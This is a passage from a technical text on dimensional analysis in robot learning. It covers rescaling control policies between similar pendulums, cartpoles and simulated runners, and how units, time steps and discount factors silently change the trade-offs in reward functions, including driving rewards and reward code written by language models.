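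The time step matters for a similar reason. A digital controller measures, computes and then holds its command until the next step. With a step of 0.025 seconds, A's controller acts about 80 times per natural period (2π√(l/g), the time of one small free swing), and B's acts about 112 times. B's step has to be 0.035 seconds for the two loops to match. Moving a policy to a smaller machine is harder, because a pendulum a hundredth as long needs steps a tenth as long, and the computer may be too slow for that. *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* also notes that exact similarity may require a different sampling time.

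The required response speed must be rescaled too. Girard's second analytical example is a computed-torque controller, which cancels gravity and returns the pendulum to upright at a frequency ω_d that the engineer picks. The rescaling is exact only if ω_d√(l/g) stays the same, so a response at 4 radians per second on A corresponds to 2.83 on B. If the engineer wants B to react as quickly in seconds as A, that is a different control problem, and rescaling A's controller doesn't solve it.

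Friction can restrict the choice further. In *Direct transfer*, the cartpole has two dimensionless parameters, the ratio of the pole's mass to the cart's and a friction group (μ_f/m_c)√(l/g), where μ_f is the friction coefficient and m_c the cart's mass. *Direct transfer* assumes that a builder can't change friction or gravity. A pole twice as long then gives a similar system only if the cart and the pole both become 1.41 times as heavy. The controller uses *model predictive control*, or MPC, which repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands from a model and carries out the first one. The experiments used the same equations for the simulated machine and the controller's model, so they leave out the modelling errors a real machine would add.

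### Girard's numerical test and his regimes

Girard also tested the theorem on the full swing-up task, which has no known formula for its solution. He computed optimal policies separately for nine contexts and checked whether they matched after conversion to dimensionless form. The nine contexts form three groups, and each group contains a regular pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy. Within a group, the torque limit and the cost weight change so that the pendulums stay similar:

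| Group | τ_max/(m g l) | q/(m g l) | Character of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.1 | motor can hold half the maximum gravity torque |
| d, e, f | 1.0 | 0.05 | large torques are expensive |
| g, h, i | 1.0 | 10 | angle errors are expensive |

Girard computed the policies with *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the goal to find the best action in every state. The algorithm chose one of 101 torques at each point on a 501 × 501 grid of angles and angular speeds, producing a table of torques for each context. Within each group, the dimensionless tables look the same in the plots, apart from small differences that Girard attributes to the grid. He doesn't report a numerical measure of these differences.

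The grid covered the same dimensionless range in every context, but the time step was fixed at 0.025 seconds, so the contexts were not perfectly similar by the standard of the previous paragraphs. The match suggests that a step this short makes little difference.

A second test used a car driving to a target position on a slippery surface. The command is the slip of the front wheel, a pure number, and a fixed curve converts slip into grip. The context consists of gravity, the wheelbase, the position and height of the centre of gravity, and a cost weight with the dimension of length. Girard again used three groups of three, with wheelbases of 1, 2 and 3 metres, and again found matching dimensionless policies. To use the 2-metre car's policy on the 3-metre car, the measured position is multiplied by 2/3 and the speed by √(2/3), and the slip command is left unchanged. The transfer assumes that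 all the cars have the same grip curve. That curve isn't a context variable, so two cars can pass the similarity test even if only one of them is on ice.

These tests confirm, as expected, that the code agrees with the theorem. A more useful result in practice is that some dimensionless groups can differ without much effect. Girard calls a region of contexts where this happens a *regime*, by analogy with aerodynamics, where air can be treated as incompressible below about 0.3 times the speed of sound.

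For the pendulum, the ratios that must match depend on R = τ_max/q. When R is below about 0.1, angle errors are penalized so heavily relative to the available torque that the best policy nearly always applies full torque in either direction. Raising q further has no effect, so a policy can be reused between two such pendulums if they have the same τ_max/(m g l). When R is 10 or more, the policy almost never reaches the torque limit, and only q/(m g l) has to match. Between these values, both ratios must match.

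Girard estimated the limits of 0.1 and 10 from plots of the policy at zero angular speed, where the behavior appears to change earlier, at R values around 0.5 and 5. Other machines would need their own analysis, and finding a regime requires solving the problem for several contexts, which is part of the work that the transfer was supposed to avoid.

### Where the guarantee ends

In the mismatched pair from the first section, the long pendulum has the small motor of 5 newton-metres. The law f_a describes the dimensionless policy only at A's torque ratio. The correct policy for the long pendulum may be qualitatively different, since a weaker motor may have to swing the pendulum back and forth more times before the pendulum has enough energy to reach the top.

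The designer can still apply the formula, but the resulting controller now depends on an arbitrary choice of scaling quantities. If the designer scales by mass, length and gravity, the controller doubles A's torque and multiplies the measured angular speed by √2. If the designer scales by mass, length and torque limit, which is equally valid, the controller leaves A's torque unchanged and doubles the measured angular speed. Every valid set would give the same controller if the pendulums were similar, but these are not, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between the two sets.

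Pascoa and colleagues measure how far two machines are from being similar by the ordinary distance between their lists of dimensionless context values, and *Direct transfer* suggests using such a distance to estimate whether a controller will still work. But a single distance does not show the direction of the change. Multiplying the available torque by ten is a large change that does little harm to a pendulum policy, while halving it is a small change that may make the swing-up fail. *Direct transfer* also suggests studying the sensitivity to each dimensionless group separately, which avoids this problem.

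Similarity also guarantees that the policy receives the same dimensionless inputs as on the original machine, if the new machine starts from a corresponding state. On a machine that is not similar, the inputs may fall outside the range of the training data, where a neural network's output can be arbitrary. Pascoa and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which engineers tuned a controller on a small model car and moved it to a simulated full-size vehicle. The controller mostly worked but needed more tuning, which they attribute to parameters of the model car that could not be matched exactly.

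### Experiments with a dimensionless learner

Charvet and colleagues tested Π-PILCO, the learning algorithm from the previous section, on a simulated pendulum and cartpole. They trained one controller on dimensionless quantities and one on quantities with physical units, each in a single environment. The training pendulum was 1 metre long and had a mass of 1 kilogram, and the training cartpole's pole was 1 metre long and had a mass of 0.1 kilogram. They then varied the mass and length and measured how often each controller succeeded in 100 episodes.

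On the pendulum, the ordinary controller already worked across a good range of masses and lengths, and the dimensionless one extended that range. The difference was much larger on the cartpole, where the ordinary controller worked only in a small region around the training values and the dimensionless one worked in a wide region. The paper shows success rates only as heat maps and gives no figure for the improvement. It gives the tested range as 0.5 to 1.5 times the training values, although its results mention pendulum masses of up to 2.4 kilograms.

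The success criterion is also loose. The printed formula counts an episode as a success if the velocities in the last step are at most 0.05, so a pendulum hanging motionless at the bottom would count. Charvet says in his thesis that an episode counts when the pole ends up vertical, so the code may have checked more than the formula does. For the cartpole, success doesn't require the cart to be at its target in the middle of the track.

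The thesis also reports failures that the paper leaves out. Both controllers struggled with pendulums longer than 1.2 metres, and the dimensionless one stabilized them in at most 20 percent of episodes. Charvet concludes that the controllers are "not maximally equivariant", because their performance still depends on the pole length used in training. His context omits the torque limit, which may be part of the reason. With the same motor, a 1.2-metre pendulum has a torque ratio one sixth lower than the training pendulum's, and the conversion doesn't account for that.

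The cartpole track shows this problem more clearly. It has walls 2 metres on either side of the centre, whatever the length of the pole. That distance is two pole lengths for the training pole, but less than one for a pole of 2.1 metres. The dimensionless controller scales up its movements with the pole and drives the cart into the wall. For some pole lengths, it used the momentum from the collision to raise the pole. When Charvet removed the walls, the controller solved the task more easily with long poles. The conversion had worked as intended, and the crashes happened because the context did not include the distance to the walls.

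### Rescaling a finished policy

Pascoa and colleagues took existing policies trained on ordinary quantities and rescaled only their inputs and outputs. They compared this with *naive transfer*, which runs the policy unchanged on the new machine.

The original simulated pendulum had a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 2 metres and a torque limit of 8 newton-metres. The tests varied all three between a tenth and ten times their original values. The cost weights and episode duration were scaled as similarity requires, so the torque ratio τ_max/(m g l) was the only tabulated group that could differ from the original. The scaled policy got a high reward in many more contexts than the naive one, and it was optimal wherever the torque ratio matched. Both policies also did as well as on the original pendulum when the new motor was stronger than necessary, because they didn't use the extra torque.

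The second test is the only one on hardware in these three groups' work. A motor turned a carbon tube with sliding weights, and the policy was a neural network trained entirely in simulation. The researchers used three masses, three lengths and three torque limits, and chose two combinations to be similar to the original:

| Pendulum | Mass (kg) | Length (m) | Torque limit (N·m) | τ_max/(m g l) | Speed factor | Torque factor |
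|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.07 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.412 | 1 | 1 |
| smaller | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.413 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| larger | 1.73 | 0.44 | 3.1 | 0.415 | 1.09 | 1.92 |

(The last three columns follow from the others.)

The scaled policy again did well in more contexts than the naive one. But the pendulum lengths are so similar that the speed correction never exceeds 9 percent. The experiment therefore mostly confirms the easier half of the theorem, that a real pendulum with nearly twice the gravity torque needs nearly twice the motor torque.

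The most complex test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Pascoa and colleagues downloaded a pretrained policy and varied the runner's total mass and leg length from half to double their original values. The scaling variables are the mass, gravity and the length of the back thigh. For a runner with twice the mass and twice the leg length, the controller halves the measured body height, divides linear speeds by √2, multiplies joint speeds by √2, and multiplies the torques by 4. The policy performed as well on similar runners as on the original.

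A similar runner of that size also needs 4 times the joint stiffness, 5.7 times the joint damping and 8 times the motor inertia. A simulator user can set these values in a file, but a robot builder has to choose from the motors in a catalogue.

To test imperfect similarity, the researchers varied the body length L from half to double its original value without adjusting anything else to match. This changes the dimensionless ratio L/l₀, so these runners are not similar to the original. Changing L alone leaves all the scaling factors at 1, so the "scaled" policy is the same as the naive policy. If the legs change too, rescaling corrects for the legs, but the policy is still transferred naively from the similar runner to the one with the wrong body length. Including L among the scaling variables wouldn't help, because no conversion can make different values of L/l₀ equal.

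The original policy still worked on a range of body lengths. It tolerates longer bodies better than shorter ones because a longer body is less likely to flip over. Rescaling extends this tolerance to larger and smaller runners but doesn't increase it.

Pascoa and colleagues claim in their abstract that the scaled policy "consistently outperforms" the naive one on non-similar contexts, but in their conclusion they say only that it generally does. All their comparisons are plots in which each dot shows the reward in one context. They give no averages or counts, so a reader can't tell how often the naive policy did better. They also expect a scaled policy to be a good starting point for retraining, but they report no retraining experiment.

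The total rewards in these plots are directly comparable across similar contexts, because Pascoa and colleagues chose the weights so that the reward is dimensionless, and the best achievable value is the same in all of them. In non-similar contexts the best achievable value changes. A pendulum with a weak motor takes longer to swing up and loses reward on the way even under a perfect policy, so a low reward can mean a bad policy or a hard task. Pascoa and colleagues therefore compare the two policies only within the same context. For one set of simulated pendulums, they also divide each reward by that of the context's optimal policy, which they could compute. For HalfCheetah the optimum is unknown, so the plots can't separate the reward a short-bodied runner loses because of the transfer from the reward it loses because of its shape.

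Their definition of context includes the simulator's time step, but neither of their tables of context variables lists it. If the step stayed fixed while the runner doubled in size, the dimensionless step shrank by a factor of √2. The good results on similar runners would then suggest that the policy still worked despite this change.

### Larger robots and other methods

*Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots* (Oke, Carter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 50 legged robots and finds that the mass of two-legged ones grows roughly with the square of leg length. If the robots differed only in size, it would grow with the cube. This finding does not in itself rule out transferring a policy between robots of different sizes, since mass is one of the scaling variables and may take any value, as long as the torque limits, stiffnesses and inertias scale to match.

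Proportions are a bigger obstacle. In the survey, the body length of four-legged robots grows with leg length to the power 0.81, so a robot with legs twice as long typically has a body only 1.75 times as long. That lowers the ratio of body to leg length by 12 percent. The HalfCheetah scaling doesn't capture this kind of change, and a lower ratio makes HalfCheetah more likely to flip. The ratio of available to required motor torque will also rarely stay constant, because published estimates of how motor torque grows with size range from the cube to the fifth power of length.

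Oke and colleagues also simulated two small walking robots at leg lengths from 2 centimetres to 1.2 metres. Walking speed grew with the square root of leg length, and the torque needed grew with mass times leg length. The policy transfer uses the same factors, so the physics of the rescaling seems to hold over a wide range of sizes. But neither robot had a learned policy, the researchers tuned the torque by hand at each size, and the foot shape that gave the highest speed did not carry over by scaling alone.

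Most roboticists who want one policy for many bodies use more varied training instead. In *domain randomization*, the simulator changes masses, lengths and friction from episode to episode so that the policy learns to handle them all. A *context-conditioned* policy also receives these values as inputs. *ManyQuadrupeds* (2023) trained a single policy on 13 simulated four-legged robots and tested it on three others, which walked reasonably well. The policy moved the legs of small robots at the highest frequency available and gave large robots slower, longer strides. Dimensional analysis predicts the same trend, because natural frequencies fall with length l as 1/√l, but the policy learned it from examples. These methods don't require the machines to be similar, but they need a simulator whose parameters can be changed, and they don't guarantee that the policy will work on a robot outside the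 training range.

None of the experiments above measures how much training variety would give the same benefit as a dimensional rescaling. Charvet excludes domain randomization by assuming that only one training environment is available, and Pascoa and colleagues compare their method only with the unscaled policy. There may be no published comparison. There also seems to be no test from 2026 in which someone rescales a learned policy and runs it on a larger real robot. The largest physical machine in this evidence is the pendulum with a weight 44 centimetres from its pivot.

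## Units in reward functions

When an engineer moves a pendulum policy to a longer pendulum, Girard's cost weight q has to change too, because it has units of torque. Most rewards in robotics contain several such weights. Consider a wheeled robot that should drive fast, use little torque and stay near a planned path:

r = w_v v − w_τ τ² − w_d d².

Here v is the speed, τ the motor torque and d the distance from the path. The formula is type-correct only if the weights give all its terms the same dimension. If the reward is a pure number, the weights need these dimensions:

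| Term | Dimension of the term | Dimension of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| speed v | L T⁻¹ | L⁻¹ T |
| squared torque τ² | M² L⁴ T⁻⁴ | M⁻² L⁻⁴ T⁴ |
| squared deviation d² | L² | L⁻² |

Requiring consistent units doesn't rule out any reward function, because hidden constants can make the units balance, just as they can in any policy formula. But writing down the units shows what the numbers mean.

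### Weights as exchange rates

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every total reward by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The scale can still affect learning algorithms, which a later section covers. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, because each ratio sets the exchange rate between two terms, or how much of one offsets a unit of the other.

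Suppose w_v is 1 per metre per second and w_τ is 0.01 per squared newton-metre. The ratio w_v/w_τ is then 100, so one extra metre per second offsets an extra 100 squared newton-metres. Driving that much faster increases the reward if torque rises from 0 to less than 10 newton-metres, or from 10 to less than 14.1. If a programmer switches the torque to foot-pounds but keeps the weight at 0.01, the first limit rises from 10 to 13.6 newton-metres. This unintentionally changes the trade-off, and the robot will use more torque for the same gain in speed.

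Published rewards often omit the units. In *PPMC RL Training Algorithm*, Blum and Yoshida (2020) trained a simulated four-wheeled lunar rover with the reward

R = 12.5 V + A/40 − Rv/100 − T/500 − Tr/18.

V is the speed towards the next waypoint, A is a reward for avoiding failures that end the episode early, and T is the torque used. The other two terms penalize driving backwards and turning. The paper doesn't give the units of V and T, so this section assumes metres per second and newton-metres. The wheels have a radius of 0.1 metres and turn at up to 2 radians per second, which makes the top speed 0.2 metres per second. Each of the two motors can produce 200 newton-metres.

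The table shows what happens if someone changes a unit but keeps 12.5 and 500:

| Units of V and T | Reward for top speed | Penalty for full torque | Torque that cancels the reward for top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s and N·m | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1,250 N·m |
| km/h and N·m | 9 | 0.8 | 4,500 N·m |
| cm/s and N·m | 250 | 0.8 | 125,000 N·m |
| m/s and N·mm | 2.5 | 800 | 1.25 N·m |

In the first three rows, the motors can't produce enough torque for the penalty to exceed the reward for driving at top speed, but in the last row they easily can. The rover has a mass of 7.5 kilograms, so on Earth it needs about 1.3 newton-metres at the wheels to climb a 10-degree slope. With torques in newton-millimetres, the penalty for climbing anything steeper would exceed the reward.

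Blum and Yoshida recommend scaling all observations to between −1 and 1 before the network receives them, but it is unclear whether the reward also uses the scaled values. If it did, top speed would add 12.5 to the reward and full torque from both motors would subtract 0.004, a ratio of about 3,100 instead of 3. The rover reached its waypoints in all 360 test runs, so the weights worked in whatever units the code used. But someone who copies the formula into a simulator with different units may get a different reward and have to retune the weights, which Blum and Yoshida call probably the most time-consuming part of the setup.

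### Travel time against jerk

Gulati, Jhurani and Kuipers (2013), in *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning*, derive the units of their weights before choosing the values. They plan trips for robots that carry people, such as intelligent wheelchairs. Passengers dislike *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, but they also want to arrive. The planner therefore minimizes

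J = t_f + w_T ∫ j_T² dt + w_N ∫ j_N² dt,

where t_f is the travel time, j_T is the jerk along the direction of travel and j_N is the jerk perpendicular to it. Without the first term, the best trip would take forever.

Jerk has the dimension L T⁻³, so squared jerk has L² T⁻⁶, and integrating over time gives L² T⁻⁵. Travel time has the dimension T, so each weight must have the dimension T/(L² T⁻⁵) = T⁶/L². If the planner works in centimetres instead of metres, every squared jerk is 10⁴ times as large, and the weights have to shrink by a factor of 10⁴.

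A straight trip of length L that starts and ends at rest shows what happens if they don't. For the smoothest such motion, the integral of squared jerk is 720 L²/t_f⁵. Minimizing t_f + 720 L² w/t_f⁵ gives

t_f = (3600 L² w)^(1/6).

With a weight of 120.7 s⁶/m², a wheelchair trip of 10 metres takes 18.75 seconds and reaches 1 metre per second. If the planner receives the distance in centimetres and still uses 120.7, the trip takes 10^(4/6) = 4.64 times as long, or 87 seconds.

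Gulati and colleagues write each weight as a product w = f ŵ. The base value ŵ carries the units, and f is a pure number that the passenger can adjust. They choose ŵ so that the peak speed on the simple trip equals the highest speed allowed, V, which gives

ŵ = (225/2048)² L⁴/V⁶.

This has the required dimension, T⁶/L², and equals the 120.7 used above for 10 metres and 1 metre per second. In the formula, L is the straight-line distance to the goal, or π times the robot's minimum turning radius if that is longer. Because travel time grows with the sixth root of the weight, a passenger who sets f to 2 lengthens the trip by only 12 percent, and doubling the travel time requires an f of 64.

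The dimension alone doesn't determine the base value. Gulati and colleagues hold the peak speed fixed, which makes short trips rough. Leaving aside the minimum on L, a trip of 1 metre would take 1.9 seconds and start with a jerk of 9.1 m/s³, a hundred times the jerk on the 10-metre trip. If a designer held the peak jerk j fixed instead, the same algebra would give w = 1/j², which also has the dimension T⁶/L² but doesn't depend on the distance.

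Gulati and colleagues argue that the same numerical weight doesn't produce similar discomfort on different tasks. On this simple trip, however, it produces the same peak jerk at every distance. Whether their base value or the constant one is better depends on what makes passengers uncomfortable, which needs to be tested in experiments on people.

### Reference scales, kernels and constraints

The most direct way to remove units from the weights is to divide each term by a reference value of the same dimension. With the rover's top speed and full torque as references, and the units assumed above, two terms of its reward become

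2.5 (V/0.2 m/s) − 0.8 (T/400 N·m).

The weights 2.5 and 0.8 are now pure numbers, and a change of units cancels inside the brackets. But the 400 newton-metre reference is far more than the rover normally needs. A 30-degree slope takes only about 3.7 newton-metres. With a more typical reference of 4 newton-metres, the same reward has a torque weight of 0.008.

The choice of reference makes no difference if the designer adjusts the weight to match, but it matters a lot if the designer normalizes the terms and then gives each a weight of 1. A torque of 4 newton-metres would then cancel 1 percent of the reward for top speed with the first reference and all of it with the second. If the reference is the motor's limit, fitting a stronger motor also reduces the penalty for the same torque.

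A *kernel* is a function that turns an error into a bounded score. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and rewarded them for following a commanded speed with

exp(−error²/σ²), where σ = 0.25.

The result lies between 0 and 1 in any units. An error of σ earns 37 percent of the maximum, and an error of 2σ earns 2 percent. But σ has a unit, and for linear speed it must be 0.25 metres per second. If the speeds arrived in kilometres per hour while σ stayed at 0.25, a robot that was off by 0.25 metres per second would earn 0.0002 percent of the maximum instead of 37 percent. Unlike the rover's speed term in centimetres per second, this term can't outweigh the rest of the reward. But it would be close to zero for all but the smallest errors, so the robot would have little reason to follow the command.

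Li and colleagues also use 0.25 for turning speed, in radians per second. This treats an error of 0.25 metres per second as equal to an error of 0.25 radians per second. The two are physically equivalent for a point 1 metre from the axis of rotation, so the choice implies a length of 1 metre. That may suit these robots, but a designer of a much smaller robot would have to reconsider it.

Several other terms in the same reward have no kernel. The torque penalty is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of the squared joint torques, so a sum of 40,000 squared newton-metres cancels the reward of 1 for following the linear speed command perfectly. That sum corresponds to 58 newton-metres at each of the four-legged robot's 12 joints, or 37 at each of the humanoid's 29. Li and colleagues also penalize squared roll and pitch speeds with a weight of 0.05. The penalty for a roll of half a radian per second is 0.0125.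 If the same roll were measured in degrees per second and the weight stayed the same, the penalty would be 41, far more than the maximum reward for following commands.

A constraint doesn't need an exchange rate between quantities. Gulati and colleagues minimize J subject to explicit limits on speed, acceleration and curvature. The planner compares a speed only with another speed, and no saving in travel time can justify exceeding the limit. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the studies that Gulati and colleagues review suggest that comfortable accelerations may differ between people, types of vehicle and positions in the vehicle. Someone can also get the limit's unit wrong. A constraint doesn't distinguish between trips that respect it, so the planner still needs J and its weights.

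Blum and Yoshida do something similar in reinforcement learning by ending an episode if the rover rolls over or turns too much. They describe such criteria as a stricter alternative to penalties. The threshold for turning stays in its own unit, but crossing it forfeits the reward the rover would have earned in the rest of the episode, and that amount depends on all the other weights.

### Rewards per step and per second

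Most simulators compute the reward once per control step and add up the results. If the reward is meant as a rate per second, the code should multiply it by the time step Δt before adding. Without this factor, doubling the control rate doubles the total. This is harmless if every term doubles, because the relative weights of the terms stay the same.

When a reward function combines terms for each step with terms for single events, their relative weight depends on the number of steps per second. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per step for driving well and a penalty of 10 for a collision. At 10 steps per second, the penalty cancels the reward from one second of good driving, but at 50 steps per second it cancels only a fifth of a second's worth.

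The relative weight of a reward term based on differences between steps also depends on the time step Δt. Li and colleagues penalize the squared change in the action from one step to the next. If Δt is halved and the robot makes the same smooth movement, each change is half as large and its square is a quarter as large. There are twice as many steps, so the total penalty halves, while the total of an ordinary per-step term doubles. The relative weight of smoothness therefore falls by a factor of four. Dividing the change by Δt before squaring it would prevent this.

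The *discount factor* γ also depends on the time step. Most reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward that is k steps away by γᵏ, so that distant rewards count less. Since k steps take k Δt seconds, one can write

γ = exp(−Δt/T), or T = −Δt/ln γ,

where T is the time after which a reward counts for 37 percent of its full value. γ is a pure number, so no unit check will object to it, but T is a duration. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list the time steps and discount factors of ten papers on learned driving. The table converts some of them, along with those of the rover and the walking robots:

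| Task | Time step | γ | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| city driving (a method called CIRL) | 100 ms | 0.9 | 0.95 s |
| walking robots | 20 ms | 0.99 | 2.0 s |
| racing game | 33 ms | 0.99 | 3.3 s |
| lunar rover | 100 ms | 0.99 | 10 s |
| roundabout | 400 ms | 0.99 | 40 s |
| traffic with lane changes | 2 s | 0.99 | 199 s |

A discount factor γ of 0.99 corresponds to a time horizon T of anywhere from two seconds to more than three minutes, depending on the length of each time step. If an engineer raises a controller's rate from 10 to 50 steps per second and leaves γ at 0.99, T falls from 10 seconds to 2. A collision five seconds ahead then counts for 8 percent of its penalty instead of 61 percent. Keeping T at 10 seconds would require a γ of 0.998.

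T is part of the context, like the time step, so an exact transfer to a pendulum twice as long requires multiplying T by √2.

In the racing game, one of the rewards is the car's speed at each step. Without discounting, these speeds add up to the distance covered, so a slow lap earns as much as a fast one. The discount factor creates the incentive to drive fast that the designers wanted.

### What a collision costs

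Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on autonomous driving, studying 10 of 19 papers in detail. Two of the checks show the exchange rate between progress and collisions. They estimated each reward function's total for three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They left out discounting, which they regard as an aid to learning rather than part of the task.

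Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it into a certain crash. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash a higher score:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Collision penalty as a distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| city driving (original paper on the CARLA simulator) | 501 | 0 | 0.02 mm |
| city driving (normalized terms) | 599 | 25 | 0.8 m |
| roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1.0 m |
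| city driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 2.8 m |
| highway | 673.9 | 0 | 7.4 m |
| city driving (separate motion planner) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 111 m |
| racing game | 532,980 | 0 | no penalty |

(The last column follows from the weights and the speeds that Knox and colleagues assume. It leaves out the reward that the car loses because the trip ends.)

The normalized reward in the second row divides the speed error by a reference scale of 40 kilometres per hour and the distance from the ideal path by a reference scale of 2 metres. It limits the heading error to between −1 and 0. All its terms are pure numbers, but the penalty for a collision is only 1, which the car offsets with a tenth of a second of good driving.

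The first row looks like a unit error. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a change in damage from none to total. That weight would make more sense if the code counted damage in a much finer unit, but Knox and colleagues report a range from 0 to 1.

A unit checker would accept every reward in the table once the weights had units. In the CARLA reward, it can confirm that the ratio of the collision weight to the progress weight is a length, as it should be, but it cannot determine whether 0.02 millimetres or 1,000 kilometres would be acceptable. Finding the problem requires comparing the reward with something outside the formula, in this case the judgment that a crash is worse than a parked car.

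The other two rewards rank the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they accept. They looked for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the total reward. At that point the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus the half trip before the crash. One of these rewards is for crossing an intersection. Success earns 0.8, staying parked −1 and a crash −10.1, so p is 0.835. With a path of 20 metres, the reward favours driving as soon as the car covers more than 0.11 kilometres per collision.

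The other reward, used by LeTS-Drive, a method for driving through crowds, requires a car to travel 1.02 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still meet the strictest requirement, LeTS-Drive's.

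The printed calculation for LeTS-Drive contains an error. It gives the crash a total of −515.71 because it omits the speed v from the collision penalty, 1000(v² + 0.5). That total would give a p of 0.817 and a distance of 0.2 kilometres. With the speed included, the crash scores about −2,342, which gives the published p of 0.9617 and distance of 1.02 kilometres.

The penalty formula also contains a hidden unit, because v² + 0.5 is dimensionally consistent only if the 0.5 is a squared speed. Knox and colleagues learned from the paper's authors that v is in metres per second. Entering v in kilometres per hour would raise the required distance from 1.02 to 10.9 kilometres per collision.

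The time step can change the accepted risk just as much. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 at each step of 0.2 seconds. Suppose an engineer shortens the steps and leaves the 0.01 alone:

| Time step | Success | Parked | Crash | p | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.835 | 110 m |
| 100 ms | 0.6 | −2 | −10.2 | 0.759 | 73 m |
| 20 ms | −1 | −10 | −11 | 0.1 | 12 m |

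At 50 steps per second, waiting is now penalized so heavily that driving scores better than staying parked even if almost nine out of ten trips end in a crash. The collision penalty is still 10, and all the units are still correct.

One argument for mild collision penalties is that a policy crashes often early in training. With a realistic penalty, not driving may earn more reward than driving badly, so the policy may learn not to drive and never gather the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a reward that favors reckless driving, because the right amount of leniency depends on how good the current policy is. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or gradually raising the collision weight to its true value during training.

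Knox and colleagues also check for other flaws, such as rewards for behavior that only correlates with good driving, or outcomes that the reward leaves out. Two findings help explain why bad exchange rates persist. All eight groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the learned behavior looked satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For the highway reward, even the first author didn't know how many simulated seconds a step lasted, so Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second.

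They also propose expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A price is still an exchange rate, but people outside the project can understand and dispute it much more easily than a weight such as 0.00002.

### Reward code written by language models

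*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes reward functions as program code. The model is given the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. It writes 16 candidate rewards per round, and the system trains a policy with each. The system then measures how well each policy does the task and keeps the five best rewards as examples for later rounds. From the second round, the model works in three roles: trying unusual ideas, making careful refinements, and combining successful rewards.

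Chang and colleagues print the instructions for all three roles. The instructions tell the model to use only variables that exist in the environment, to write code that compiles, and to keep the terms numerically stable and balanced. Terms from the role for unusual ideas must also be "physically plausible", and each should preferably stay between −5 and 5. None of the instructions mentions units or dimensions, and the paper describes no step that checks them. This finding applies only to R2E, since other systems may have different instructions.

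In one of the printed examples, where two robot hands lift a pot, the first reward and its later versions all add the pot's linear speed to its angular speed. Assuming the usual simulator units, this treats 1 metre per second as equal to 1 radian per second. But a rotation of 1 radian per second moves a point 10 centimetres from the axis at only 0.1 metres per second. The reward therefore penalizes rotation ten times as heavily as straight movement that gives that point the same speed. This weighting may be what the task needs, but nothing in the code suggests that anyone considered it.

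The first version also follows an instruction to give each exponential its own named scale, such as 0.1 for the pot's distance from the goal. These scales serve the same purpose as σ in the kernels. The later versions replace them with unnamed multipliers such as 6.0 and 4.0. The 6.0 multiplies the distance between the hands and the handles, so its units must be inverse metres. At a combined distance of 10 centimetres, the grasping term is 0.55. If the simulator supplied distances in centimetres, the term would be practically zero.

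The trial runs provide some protection, because a reward whose units prevented the policy from learning would score badly and the system would drop it. On six simulated tasks, R2E's average score was 2.49, on a scale where rewards written by the tasks' designers score 1. But all candidates for a task train in the same simulator, with the same units, so the trial runs can't reveal a constant that would fail after a change of units. The system also selects rewards by task performance alone, such as forward speed for a simulated four-legged walker, so it will keep a reward that achieves high speed through an exchange rate that a person would reject.

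## Learning and control algorithms that depend on the choice of units

A robot can move differently after its programmer switches from metres to centimetres, even if the programmer converts every input and reward weight correctly. The usual cause is an algorithm that adds the squares of quantities with different dimensions. Suppose one joint of an arm turns at 3 radians per second and another slides at 4 metres per second. The square root of the sum of the squares gives a combined speed of 5. In centimetres per second, the slider's 4 becomes 400, and the combined speed is also about 400, nearly all of it from the slider.

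The *Euclidean length* of a list of speeds combines them into one number. Algorithms use such lengths to pick the smallest joint motion, the smallest change to a policy or an even spread of random actions. When a list mixes physical dimensions, the choice of units determines what counts as small or even.

### From hand velocity to joint speeds

Engineers often specify the velocity of a robot's hand and let software find the joint speeds. A learned policy may also output a hand velocity. To compute the joint speeds, the software uses the *Jacobian* J, a matrix that gives the hand's velocity per unit of speed in each joint. If q̇ is the list of joint speeds, the hand's velocity is v = J q̇.

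If J is square and invertible, there is exactly one solution, and it is correct in any units. But an arm with more joints than it needs can make the same hand movement in infinitely many ways. The *Moore–Penrose inverse*, the standard tool for this case, gives the joint speeds with the smallest Euclidean length. If no joint speeds produce the desired velocity, it minimizes the Euclidean length of the error.

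Take a slider on a horizontal rail, with a rod of length a hinged to it and pointing straight up. If the slider moves at speed ṡ and the rod turns in the same direction at ω, the tip moves at v = aω + ṡ. Minimizing ω² + ṡ² gives

ω = av/(a² + 1), ṡ = v/(a² + 1).

For a rod of 1 metre and a desired tip speed of 1 metre per second, the result depends on the length unit:

| Length unit | a | Turning speed | Sliding speed |
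|---|---|---|---|
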